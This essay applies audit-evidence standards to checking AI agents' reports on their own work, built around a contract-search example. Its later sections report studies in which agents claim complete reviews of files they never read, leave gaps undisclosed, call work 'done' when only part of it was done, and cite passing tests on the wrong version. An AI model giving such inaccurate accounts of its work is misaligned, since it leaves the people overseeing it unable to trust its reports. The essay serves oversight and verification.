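# Audit evidence rankings as a model for weighing what AI agents say about their work

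## How auditors rank evidence

Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach an opinion on a company's accounts. Auditing standards treat some kinds as more trustworthy than others. A bank's letter to the auditor normally counts for more than the finance director's word about the bank balance, and a stock count the auditor attended counts for more than a list from the warehouse manager.

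People who give work to an AI agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as email or a file editor, face a similar problem when the agent reports back. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 supplier contracts for a company and reports that 37 of them contain a change-of-control clause, which gives the supplier certain rights if the company changes hands. It also reports that it has emailed those 37 suppliers. The person who set the task must decide whether to accept the work, and may have read only the agent's report. Auditors have spent most of a century studying how much weight such an account deserves and what to check it against.

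### What an audit is for

A company's management prepares its accounts, which set out what the company owns, what it owes and what it earned over a period. Most readers of the accounts are outsiders, such as shareholders and lenders, who cannot inspect the ledgers themselves. Company law and stock-exchange rules therefore require many companies to hire an auditor, an accountant from an independent firm who examines the accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. To reach "reasonable assurance", the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of approving seriously wrong accounts to an acceptably low level, but the opinion is not a guarantee.

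The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which national boards adopt, sometimes with small changes. ISA 500 covers audit evidence, and a current text of it is *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB). For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules, and its counterpart to ISA 500 is *AS 1105*.

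Auditors often question managers because managers know the company best. But the audit examines the managers' own work. Their pay, the share price and the company's loan terms may depend on the figures, and they control the ledgers, staff and files that would expose a false one. Honest managers can also be sure of a figure that is wrong. Managers' answers therefore carry more weight when they reveal a problem. Under the XRB text of ISA 500, asking questions may turn up a misstatement, but asking alone ordinarily does not provide enough evidence that there is none. Under the PCAOB's stricter rule, questioning company staff is never enough by itself to support a claim that matters to the audit.

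Auditors now routinely write to a company's customers and attend its stock count. Both checks became standard after a scandal in December 1938 at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company. Its president, known as F. Donald Coster, was Philip Musica, a swindler with earlier convictions. He and his brothers, who also used false names, had invented a trade in crude drugs that the company supposedly ran through Canada. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, found that about $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets did not exist. Roughly $10 million of that was stock and $9 million was money owed by customers.

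The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had largely followed the practice of the day. They examined the paperwork for the drug trade, which was consistent because the brothers had produced it. They had not gone to a warehouse to look for the drugs or written to customers to ask whether they owed the money. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants, then the profession's national body, made both steps normal procedure wherever practicable and reasonable.

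### Sufficiency and appropriateness

The McKesson & Robbins auditors had plenty of documents, but their evidence was weak in a way that more documents could not fix. Auditing standards now distinguish the quantity of evidence, called sufficiency, from its quality, called appropriateness. Appropriateness has two parts, relevance and reliability.

Auditors need more evidence when the risk that a figure is wrong is higher, and less when the evidence is better. But the PCAOB states that more of the same type of evidence "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence", while ISA 500 uses the softer "may not". For example, when one group in the fake drug trade writes the order, the invoice and the shipping note, the later documents add almost nothing to the first, because whatever would make the first false would make the others false too. Agreement is worth more between records of different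 origin or kind. The XRB edition makes this point about outside evidence that supports a company's internal records.

Relevance is whether the evidence bears on the question, and it is easy to misjudge. ISA 500 illustrates it with accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the company has overstated its debts can check each recorded debt. If the auditor suspects that the company has left debts out, that test won't find them, because they are not in the records. The auditor has to look where an unrecorded debt would leave a trace, in payments after the year end, unpaid invoices, statements from suppliers, and delivery notes with no matching invoice. The same limit applies to the contract search. Rereading the 37 contracts could show that some of them lack the clause, but it could not reveal any contracts that the search missed.

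Evidence can also be relevant to one claim about an item but not to another. Evidence that stock exists, for example, does not show what it is worth. The PCAOB adds that relevance depends on the timing of a test and on the level of detail in the information. A yearly sales total, for example, does not show an auditor whether a sale belongs to December or January.

### The generalisations about reliability

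Auditors come closest to ranking evidence when they judge its reliability, which depends on its source, its nature and the circumstances in which they obtained it. ISA 500 gives five generalisations about reliability and AS 1105 gives four, and the two lists partly overlap.

Evidence from independent sources outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. If the accounts show $2 million in the bank, a reply from the bank is better evidence than a page from the company's own cash ledger. The PCAOB version requires the outsider to be "knowledgeable" as well as independent. ISA 500 mentions knowledge only among the exceptions, so someone who reads its five points without the surrounding paragraph could overrate an uninformed outsider.

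Evidence that the company generates itself is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. A control is a procedure for preventing or catching errors, such as a sales system that records a sale only after the warehouse has logged a dispatch. A sales ledger from such a system deserves more trust than a spreadsheet that anyone in the office can edit. The American standard, AS 1105, also explicitly covers controls within the company's computer systems and extends to information that the company received electronically from someone else. For example, a bank statement that the finance department downloads and forwards comes from outside the company, but the company has handled it. The auditor must find out where such information came from and how the company received and kept it, and must then test either whether the company altered it or the controls that would have prevented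 this.

Evidence the auditor obtains directly ranks above evidence obtained indirectly or by inference. For example, if a shop has a rule that two people count the day's takings together, watching them do it is better evidence that the rule works than asking the manager whether they do. This entry is nearly the same in both lists.

Unlike the PCAOB list, ISA 500 has an entry that ranks documents above oral evidence in general. Its example is that a written record made during a meeting is more reliable than what a participant says about the meeting later. The two accounts differ in timing as well as form. The author of the written record had less time to forget, and may have had less reason to distort what happened. The distinction between timing and form matters for AI agents, whose final reports are written but come after the work, like the participant's later account.

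Finally, originals are more reliable than photocopies, faxes and scans. A signed lease is better evidence of the rent than a scan, in which someone could have changed a digit. The reliability of converted documents depends on the controls over their conversion and storage. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts at spotting forgeries, but an auditor who sees signs that a document is not authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without disclosure, must change or add to the planned work.

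### What each procedure can show

The generalisations apply to evidence the auditor already has. Auditors obtain evidence through one or more of seven procedures, each of which leaves some questions unanswered.

- Inspection means examining a record or physically examining an asset. Seeing a machine on the factory floor is good evidence that it exists. It does not settle who owns the machine or what it is worth.
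- Observation means watching other people carry out a process, such as a stock count. It covers only the moment of watching, and people may work differently when they know that an auditor is there.
- Confirmation means obtaining a written reply directly from an outside party. Auditors use it for balances and also for terms: a customer can state whether anyone has modified a contract, or whether there is a side agreement that affects when the company may book the sale. The reply has to be genuine, and fraudsters have forged them.
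- Recalculation checks arithmetic. It will catch a column of figures that does not add up, and it will pass a column of invented figures that does.
- Reperformance means that the auditor independently carries out a procedure or control that the company's staff carried out originally, for example matching the cash ledger to the bank statement again to see whether the result agrees.
- Analytical procedures compare a figure with what other information would lead one to expect. A hotel with 100 rooms at $150 a night cannot earn more than about $5.5 million a year from them, so room revenue of $8 million needs an explanation. The comparison shows that something is off without showing what.
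- Inquiry means asking knowledgeable people, inside or outside the company. It can supply facts that the auditor did not know to look for. On management's intentions there may be little else to go on, and the auditor then considers whether management has done what it said in the past, what reasons it gives and whether it is able to carry out the plan. Auditors also ask management to put certain answers into signed written representations.

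In practice auditors combine different kinds of evidence. Take a retailer whose accounts show 10,000 televisions worth $3 million. To check that the televisions exist, the auditor watches how staff count them, opens some of the boxes and recounts a few shelves. Supplier invoices show what the retailer paid, and recalculation shows whether quantity times cost comes to $3 million. Neither shows whether the televisions will still sell at that price, so the auditor looks at sales after the year end. If some of the stock sits in another firm's warehouse, a confirmation from that firm helps, provided that the firm is real and independent of the retailer, which would have been the main concern in the McKesson & Robbins case.

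### Exceptions to the ranking

ISA 500 introduces its five generalisations as ones that "may be useful" but are "subject to important exceptions". It does not support grading every piece of evidence on a fixed scale, with outside confirmations at the top and management's word at the bottom.

Evidence from outside the company is not always reliable. If a clerk at a customer's office signs and returns the auditor's letter without opening the ledger, the reply is independent but weak evidence, because the clerk does not know whether it is correct. An expert hired by management may know the subject but lack objectivity. A property valuer, for example, may be competent and work for a separate firm, but management pays for the valuation and would like it to be high. The PCAOB requires the auditor to assess whether the company can significantly affect such an expert's judgement through employment,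 ownership, contracts or family ties. The more it can, the more persuasive the evidence the auditor should obtain about the expert's work.

Independence depends more on the particular piece of information than on the organisation that supplies it. ISA 500 gives the example of a firm that publishes general data on property prices in a region and also values a company's buildings on commission. The published data count as coming from an external source because the firm produces them for a broad range of users, none of whom has much influence over them. The commissioned valuation does not count as external information.

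The XRB text lists many factors that may matter when auditors weigh outside information: the source's authority, competence and track record, the company's ability to influence the source, the auditor's past experience with it, any disclaimers, and whether other evidence contradicts the information. To check a central bank's inflation figure, the auditor may only need to look at the bank's website. If a source is not credible and there is no other to compare it with, the auditor may have to examine the source's methods. If that does not provide enough evidence, the auditor has to consider whether the gap limits the audit opinion.

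When pieces of evidence conflict, both standards require the auditor to do whatever further work is necessary to resolve the inconsistency, and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit. This is the clearest sign that the ranking is not a ladder, on which the higher item would simply win. Say a customer confirms that it owes $40,000 while the company's ledger shows $50,000. The customer's reply ranks higher, but the customer may have overlooked an invoice or sent a payment that had not yet arrived. Or the company may have invented a sale, in which case the auditor has reason to doubt other sales too. The ranking does not distinguish between these cases, though it is a good guide to what to look for first and how far to trust a record that nothing contradicts.

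### The 2026 proposal to revise ISA 500

On 5 August 2026 the IAASB (2026) published proposed revisions of ISA 500 and two related standards, ISA 330 on how auditors respond to identified risks and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. Comments close on 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. In its work plan, the IAASB (2026) aims to finish the standards in the fourth quarter of 2027. They would apply to accounting periods that begin roughly 18 months after approval, so the present wording will stay in use until about the middle of 2029 if the plan holds.

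The board's reasons include changes in technology and a wish for auditors to apply more professional skepticism, the questioning attitude that the standards require. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), summarises the changes. At present an auditor must "consider" the relevance and reliability of information. Under the draft the auditor must evaluate them, and must back the judgement on reliability by testing the relevant controls or by some other procedure. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied a procedure to it, so a folder of unexamined invoices would not yet be evidence, however good the invoices were. The draft of ISA 330 adds that auditors must not favour evidence that supports the accounts or exclude evidence that contradicts them.

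The larger change is a set of five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor judges which of them matter for a given test. If a bank statement came through the finance department, authenticity would probably matter most, because someone might have edited the file. For a sales listing from the company's own system, the main concerns are accuracy and completeness, and for a commissioned valuation, the main concern is bias. Auditors still would not have to consider the authenticity of every record. The board seems to have wavered on this. In papers for its March 2026 meeting, the AUASB (2026) noted that the sentence saying so had been dropped from an earlier text, but the point was back by August.

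It is less clear whether the five generalisations will survive. The AUASB does not mention removing or keeping them in its list of key changes. It does make clear that auditors would consider the source of information as well as its attributes when evaluating it. According to the March papers, the source may affect which attributes are significant and how much checking the auditor needs to do. So the origin of a record would remain important even if the five generalisations were removed. It would give auditors a reason to check particular things about the record, whereas under the current text it creates a general presumption of more or less trust.

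The IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2022), an earlier draft that never became a final standard, already included a set of attributes. People the board consulted at the time reported that the growing number of information sources had made it harder to judge how much evidence is enough. A delegator with an agent's report and a pile of computer logs faces a similar problem, and may find it more useful to ask which attribute of a log is in doubt than where the log ranks.

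### From auditing to AI agents

In this comparison, an AI agent has the role of management, because it both does the work and writes the account of it. That account is the work report, usually the agent's last message. The auditor's role belongs to the delegator, the person or organisation that gave the agent the task and must decide whether to accept the result.

| In an audit | In delegated work | In the contract search |
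|---|---|---|
| Management | Agent | The AI model that read the 1,000 contracts and sent the emails |
| Accounts | Work report | The message that 37 contracts contain the clause and that 37 suppliers have had an email |
| Auditor | Delegator | The person who asked for the search and must now accept or reject it |

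## Splitting an agent's report into claims that can be checked

Auditors split a set of accounts into claims, which they call assertions, and look for evidence on each one separately. The line for stock alone includes the claims that the goods exist, that the company owns them, that they are worth the stated amount, and that the list is complete.

A delegator can split a work report in the same way. In the contract search, the agent reports that it reviewed all 1,000 supplier contracts, found 37 with a change-of-control clause and emailed all 37 suppliers. That one sentence contains at least five assertions:

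- The agent read every one of the 1,000 contracts.
- Each of the 37 contracts has the clause.
- None of the other 963 contracts has it.
- The agent sent the 37 emails.
- The agent sent no other email.

The agent stated only three of these. The delegator infers that the other 963 contracts lack the clause, and that no other supplier received an email. Similarly, under the PCAOB standard, managers who present their accounts as fair make assertions "implicitly or explicitly", and the auditor has to test both kinds. In the contract search, an unstated assertion may matter most, because if the agent missed a clause, a supplier could have a right to end its contract after a sale of the company, and nobody at the company would know.

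Splitting the report also raises small questions that are easy to miss in the original sentence. For example, the 37 contracts may not be with 37 different suppliers. If one supplier has two contracts with the clause, there are only 36 suppliers to email, and something in the report is wrong.

### Categories of assertion

Auditors sort assertions into standard categories so that they don't forget to test one. The PCAOB lists five: existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. The international standard on assessing risks, ISA 315, has a longer list. According to a study guide from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, that list treats the year's transactions separately from the balances at the year end and has separate entries for accuracy, cut-off and classification.

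| Category | In a company's accounts | In the contract search |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence or existence | Recorded sales took place and recorded assets exist | The 37 clauses and the 37 emails are real |
| Completeness | The accounts leave nothing out | The agent read all 1,000 contracts, missed no clause and left no email out of its report |
| Valuation or accuracy | The amounts are right | Details that the agent gives, such as the notice period in each clause, are right |
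| Cut-off | Each sale is in the correct year | The agent read the version of each contract that is now in force |
| Classification | Each item is in the correct account | The agent has not listed some other kind of clause as a change-of-control clause |
| Rights and obligations | The company owns its assets and owes its debts | The agent had permission to send the emails |
| Presentation | The descriptions are clear and relevant | The report does not hide the fact that some files would not open |

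Occurrence and completeness carry over to agent work almost unchanged, and they cover most of what a delegator needs to know. Valuation matters only where the agent gives figures or other details. The rights and obligations category fits least well, because an agent owns nothing. Its nearest equivalent is authority, which is worth keeping because an agent can accurately report that it sent 37 emails that nobody had allowed it to send. The PCAOB's standards allow this kind of adaptation, as long as the categories are good enough to identify the kinds of error that could occur.

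A report can mislead through its presentation without containing a false sentence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final reports with the transcripts. A transcript is the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results kept by the harness, the software that runs the agent. The study distinguished explicit overclaims, in which the agent says it reviewed everything although it never saw some of the files, from omissions, in which it does not mention the gap. An explicit overclaim about the contracts would be a false assertion of completeness, while an omission would be a failure of presentation that left the delegator just as badly informed.

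### Direction of testing

Occurrence and completeness need tests that run in opposite directions. In ACCA's guide, the auditor tests whether recorded sales took place by tracing sales ledger entries back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To test whether the ledger is complete, the auditor follows customer orders forward to the ledger, because a missing sale has no ledger entry to trace.

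In the contract search, the list of 37 corresponds to the ledger. Suppose that 45 of the 1,000 contracts contain the clause, and that the agent listed 33 of them plus four that don't. A delegator who rereads the 37 will catch the four false finds and may conclude that the agent is right about 90% of the time. But the agent also missed 12 of the 45 clauses, all in the other 963 contracts. Even if all 37 finds had been correct, the agent could have missed anywhere from zero to 963 clauses. Only checking the 963 can narrow that range, though a sample of them may be enough.

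This is inconvenient, because rereading the 963 contracts would take much longer than rereading the 37. Evidence in other records can help, as it does with unrecorded debts. In one of ACCA's sample exam questions, the way to find equipment missing from the asset register is to read the repairs account, where a clerk may have recorded a new machine as a repair. For contracts, the delegator could search the text of the 963 for "change of control", or ask the legal department which suppliers negotiated special terms. A hit would be strong evidence of a missed clause, but no hits would be weaker evidence that there are none, since a lawyer can describe a sale of the company's shares in other words.

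The emails need tests in both directions too. Looking for each of the 37 suppliers in the mail system's log shows whether the emails went out. Checking each recipient in the log against the 37 suppliers shows whether the agent wrote to anyone else. The result of checking "all 1,000" also depends on where the test starts. The transcript may show that the agent opened every file in the folder, but the folder may not hold every contract. To check that, a delegator would start from the list of suppliers the company pays and look for a contract for each.

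### Deciding what the words mean

Some claims cannot be tested until someone has decided what they mean. Accountants who check things other than past accounts, such as a company's sustainability report, work under a standard called ISAE 3000. Before they accept a job, they must establish that there are suitable criteria for judging the subject. Under the XRB edition, criteria should allow different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results, and vague descriptions of what someone expects do not qualify.

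ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives customer satisfaction as an example. One person might measure it by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. Both measures are reasonable, but they can give different answers. ICAEW also suggests a test for laws and regulations that is useful for instructions to an agent. If two materially different versions of the same information could both comply with a rule, the rule is probably too vague to check anything against.

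The instruction to find change-of-control clauses may well fail that test. Many contracts forbid either side to transfer the contract without consent, and some treat a merger as a transfer. The right answer might be 60 contracts if such clauses count and 37 if they don't, so two agents could return different lists and both have followed the instruction. A delegator who settles the definition only after seeing a list will be tempted to choose the definition that makes that list correct.

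"Read" also needs a definition. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched once the agent's context contained at least one line that appears in no other file, whether the agent got it by opening the file, searching or running a bulk command. Seeing the file's name did not count. They chose this lenient standard deliberately. Among the runs in which agents touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the unique lines. An agent that looked at only the first page of each contract would pass, although the clause may be on page 30. Searching for key terms can be a sensible way to do the job, but then the accurate claim is that the agent searched the contracts, which a delegator would check differently.

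### Auditable claims

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turn this preparation into a general method. They adapt it from the preconditions in ISAE 3000, and apply it to the things organisations say about their agents. For them a claim is auditable when four things are specified in advance:

- the policy that the agent's actions should meet, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
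- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "our agent is safe" is too vague to check against records. A claim that can be checked gets one of three verdicts. It is contradicted if the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action within its scope, and each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the checker names the missing record. The third verdict is useful because a delegator who finds no sign of a problem can easily treat that as proof that there was none.

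A claim about every case is easier to contradict than to support. If an agent claims that a person approves every email, one unapproved email is enough to contradict it, but supporting it takes evidence about all the emails, including any that the agent did not log.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that summarises the documents in a law firm's matter folder and sends them by email. They made up the case for teaching and did not run an agent. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorisation server that names the recipient and the exact attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. The relevant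 records are the log that the agent writes, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

The evidence then comes in five states:

- In State A the checker has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but lets the agent write to any address. The claim is undecidable, because a configuration does not record what the agent sent.
- In State B all three logs agree on one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment. This email complied, but the claim about March still needs a match for every other delivery.
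- In State C the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, and the gateway delivered the email to a press address. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant for it. This one email contradicts the claim, although the user may well have meant to send it.
- In State D the agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The email is undecidable. Treating the missing grant as a violation would be a mistake, because a grant may have existed. The lost log is a separate failure of record-keeping.
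- In State E the agent's log is digitally signed and passes verification, but it lists three emails where the gateway shows four. The fourth is undecidable, because other people may use the same account.

Zhao and colleagues use the case to derive three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent. Coverage requires evidence that would expose an action missing from the agent's log, such as an independent record that the agent neither writes nor can change. Authorisation requires evidence that a person approved the particular action, including details such as the recipient, and not only that someone clicked a button in the agent's own interface. The checker must also test completeness separately from integrity, because a signature protects the entries in a log but does not reveal an action that the agent never logged. They acknowledge that auditors already apply tests like these. Agents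 make the tests harder to meet, since often nothing except the agent's log records what it did.

They also prove, under stated assumptions, that the conditions are necessary. The argument compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved third and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the two signed logs are identical too.

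The model assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their records but never invent them, and that independent systems always record accurately. State C relies on the agent not inventing entries, because the agent's own entry ties the email to the agent. If the agent might make up log entries, a checker would need another record to establish who sent the email. The conditions are also not sufficient, because a gateway log doesn't cover emails that bypass the gateway.

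Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method, and they leave out sampling, the independence of the auditor, and materiality (whether an error is big enough to affect a decision), all of which matter in a professional audit. Without materiality, the verdicts are strict. One missed clause in 1,000 contracts contradicts the claim that the agent found them all, although the delegator might have accepted a search that missed one.

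### One claim from the contract search

The four elements are easier to apply to a small claim such as "I emailed all 37 suppliers". The policy is the final wording of the delegator's instruction, which was to send the approved notice for each contract on the list to the address the contract gives for notices. The claim covers emails sent from the agent's account to outside addresses during the task. The records are the list of 37, which the agent wrote; the contracts, which give the addresses; and the delivery log of the company's mail gateway, which the IT department runs.

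The claim that the notice went to all 37 addresses is supported if the log shows a delivery to each one. If a delivery is missing, the claim is contradicted when the log is complete for the period and undecidable when the log has a gap. The claim that the agent sent no other email can be supported only by a complete log, but a single extra email from the agent contradicts it. A partial log could therefore support the first claim and leave the second open.

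Neither verdict would show that the agent wrote to the right suppliers. If it missed a supplier's clause, that supplier received no email, but "I emailed all 37" would still be true.

### Claims that are too vague

Agents often leave all this out of their reports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected conversations in which a software developer challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of the 339 claims they classified, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often in very general words. The sample contains only problems that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so the proportions may differ among errors that nobody caught.

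In one case an agent had to replace text fields for a web domain with drop-down menus. It changed one form, checked that the software still built, and reported "All changes are in place". Other controls on the same page still had text fields. In another case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user cared about was unchanged. A reader naturally takes "done" to mean that the whole request is complete, but the agent's evidence covered only one form in the first case and a set of tests in the second.

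The usual claim of this type is "all working", which leaves out for whom, with which inputs and in which version. A delegator can send such a claim back before checking anything. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of completion name the item or version it concerns, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it and what remains unchecked. For the contract search, an adequate version might be that the agent opened 988 of the 1,000 files, could not read 12 scans, and found the clause in 37 of the files it could read. This is less reassuring than "all reviewed", but the delegator can see where to look next. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether reports written this way lead people to better decisions.

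### Evidence for a different claim

An agent can support a specific claim with real evidence for a different claim. This is harder to spot than vagueness, because a delegator who checks the evidence will find that it is real. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on a company's live system. The health check had passed, but on the older version, which was still running. In another, an agent used a stand-in for the real program to test whether a plug-in would start. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would not hang, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

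The same error occurs in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents. In one set of its tasks, six reports made claims that the records contradicted. In four of them, the builder said that code worked or that it had verified the code, but the final version of that code, or of the relevant part, had never run. An auditor would recognise this as a cut-off problem, because the evidence is sound but predates the version it is supposed to support.

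A test can even pass because of the wrong event. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a web framework. Programs often hold text briefly before displaying it, and a "flush" command forces it out at once. The task was to fix one place in Django where this command had no effect. A model called Qwen3-Coder instead made the program flush after every piece of text it wrote. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The writes had triggered flushes, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and gave the command alone, no flush happened. The repair also broke output channels that accept text but have no flush command. This is one repair by a small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

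For the contract search, the equivalent would be a mail log showing that the agent's account sent exactly 37 emails on the right day, which matches the count in the report. But if four of them were progress updates to the delegator, at most 33 could have gone to suppliers. The log supports the claim that 37 emails left the account. To test whether each of the 37 suppliers received one, the delegator has to match the recipients and notices to the contracts one by one.

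## How often agents' reports are wrong, and how much to doubt them

Auditors first estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong, because riskier claims need more evidence. A delegator can do the same, because researchers have begun to measure how often agents' reports are wrong. The two studies that counted whole reports found that 37% and 55% misled the reader in some way, but they used different tasks and defined a misleading report differently.

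### False claims of a complete review

The measurement closest to the contract search comes from OverclaimBench, a set of tests that Smyth and colleagues built for their study. In each test, an agent reviews a folder of files. Two of the five tasks use text, and the agent either turns a software team's backlog into a plan or vets mathematical proofs before sign-off. The other three use code, and the agent audits the security of a billing service, reviews the configuration of some cloud servers, or decides whether a payments service is ready to ship. The instructions put no pressure on the agent and ask it to report how it scoped the review. Every task fits within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so lack of room cannot explain a skipped file.

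The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' harnesses, and the four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. A program used the tool results to list the files the agent had touched. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared that list with the agent's report and classified the report's claims.

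In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It admitted the gap in 152 of them, claimed a complete review in 409 and did not mention the gap in 213. That makes 622 misleading reports, or 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all runs.

| Model | Runs that left a file untouched | Share of those with a misleading report | Misleading reports among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
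| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 67% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 82% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 95% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 85% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% | 62% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 96% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks only) | 100% | 85% | 85% |

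Models also misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files untouched, it either admitted the gap (25 runs) or claimed a complete review (36 runs). Grok-4.6 made only 8 false claims but didn't mention the gap in 54 reports. A delegator who checks only for false statements would miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

Using several agents did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which the main agent starts and gives part of the work. In both the Claude and GPT families, requiring subagents raised the share of runs that touched every file. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, misleading reports became more common in the Claude family and no less common in the GPT family. Depending on the model, the agent did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of incomplete reviews with subagents.

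The researchers planted one to four defects in each task and recorded which lines an agent would need to see to find each one. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. This difference mostly reflects how much the agents read. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and fewer than 2% when they had not. The two miss rates pool tasks of different difficulty, so comparing them does not isolate an effect of the false claim itself.

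Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8% of the defects, the most of any group. Their reports were still more useful than the false ones, because the reader knew not to rely on them. Reports of complete reviews also warrant some doubt, since agents that touched every file still missed 32.4% of the defects.

The 67.9% does not apply to every task. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding on purpose, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by running Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. An agent that has to read ten short files would probably do better. The figure could also be too low, because an agent counts as having read a file after reading a single line of it, and a model that suspects a test may report more honestly than it does in ordinary use. The contract search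 is also larger than any of these tasks. At 5,000 words each, 1,000 contracts come to five million words, more than a model can take in at once, so the rate of incomplete reviews could easily be higher there.

### Errors in real coding sessions

Benchmarks show what agents do on tasks that researchers choose. The best records of ordinary work come from programmers who publish the logs of their sessions with coding agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used the model GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They then ran a second pass with the same model, which discarded almost half of the candidates for lack of evidence and left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93% as genuine.

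Inaccurate self-reporting, in which the agent misstated the status of its own work, occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. Only violations of the developer's explicit constraints (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. The 22.58% is a share of the problems that developers complained about, not an error rate for reports, and it leaves out every false report that nobody noticed.

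The same definition affects the figures on self-correction. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99% and only after the developer objected in 91.49%. Agents may correct themselves more often than this, because the data exclude mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained. The safer conclusion is that agents seldom withdraw a false report unprompted once it has reached a developer.

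Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of problems per user message fell. Part of the rise may come from a shift toward command-line sessions late in the period. Inaccurate reports made up 26.66% of the problems in those sessions, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, and 20.36% in code editors, where they usually follow the work more closely. Within each setting, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

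Yang and colleagues measured how many reports contain an error, whether or not a user noticed it. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, and obtained 435 usable work reports, at most one per session. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They labelled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not merely because a test was absent.

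The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24% of the total. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more, so a delegator who finds one should expect others in the same report. The count may be low, because the total includes reports with some claims that the records could not settle. The sessions also come from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and may not represent work inside companies.

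Yang and colleagues also sorted their 339 conceded claims into four categories with eleven subtypes. The percentages total slightly more than 100 because a claim can belong to several categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes | What it could look like in the contract search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Incomplete work, conditions the work does not handle, an intermediate result treated as proof of the outcome | "All contracts reviewed", although 12 scans would not open |
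| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities, wrong account of actions, wrong result of a check | "37 contracts", although the list has 36 rows |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes, incorrect rules | "The scans failed because they have passwords", which the agent never checked |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source, wrong object, wrong version | A clause from an expired contract, which the report places in the current one |

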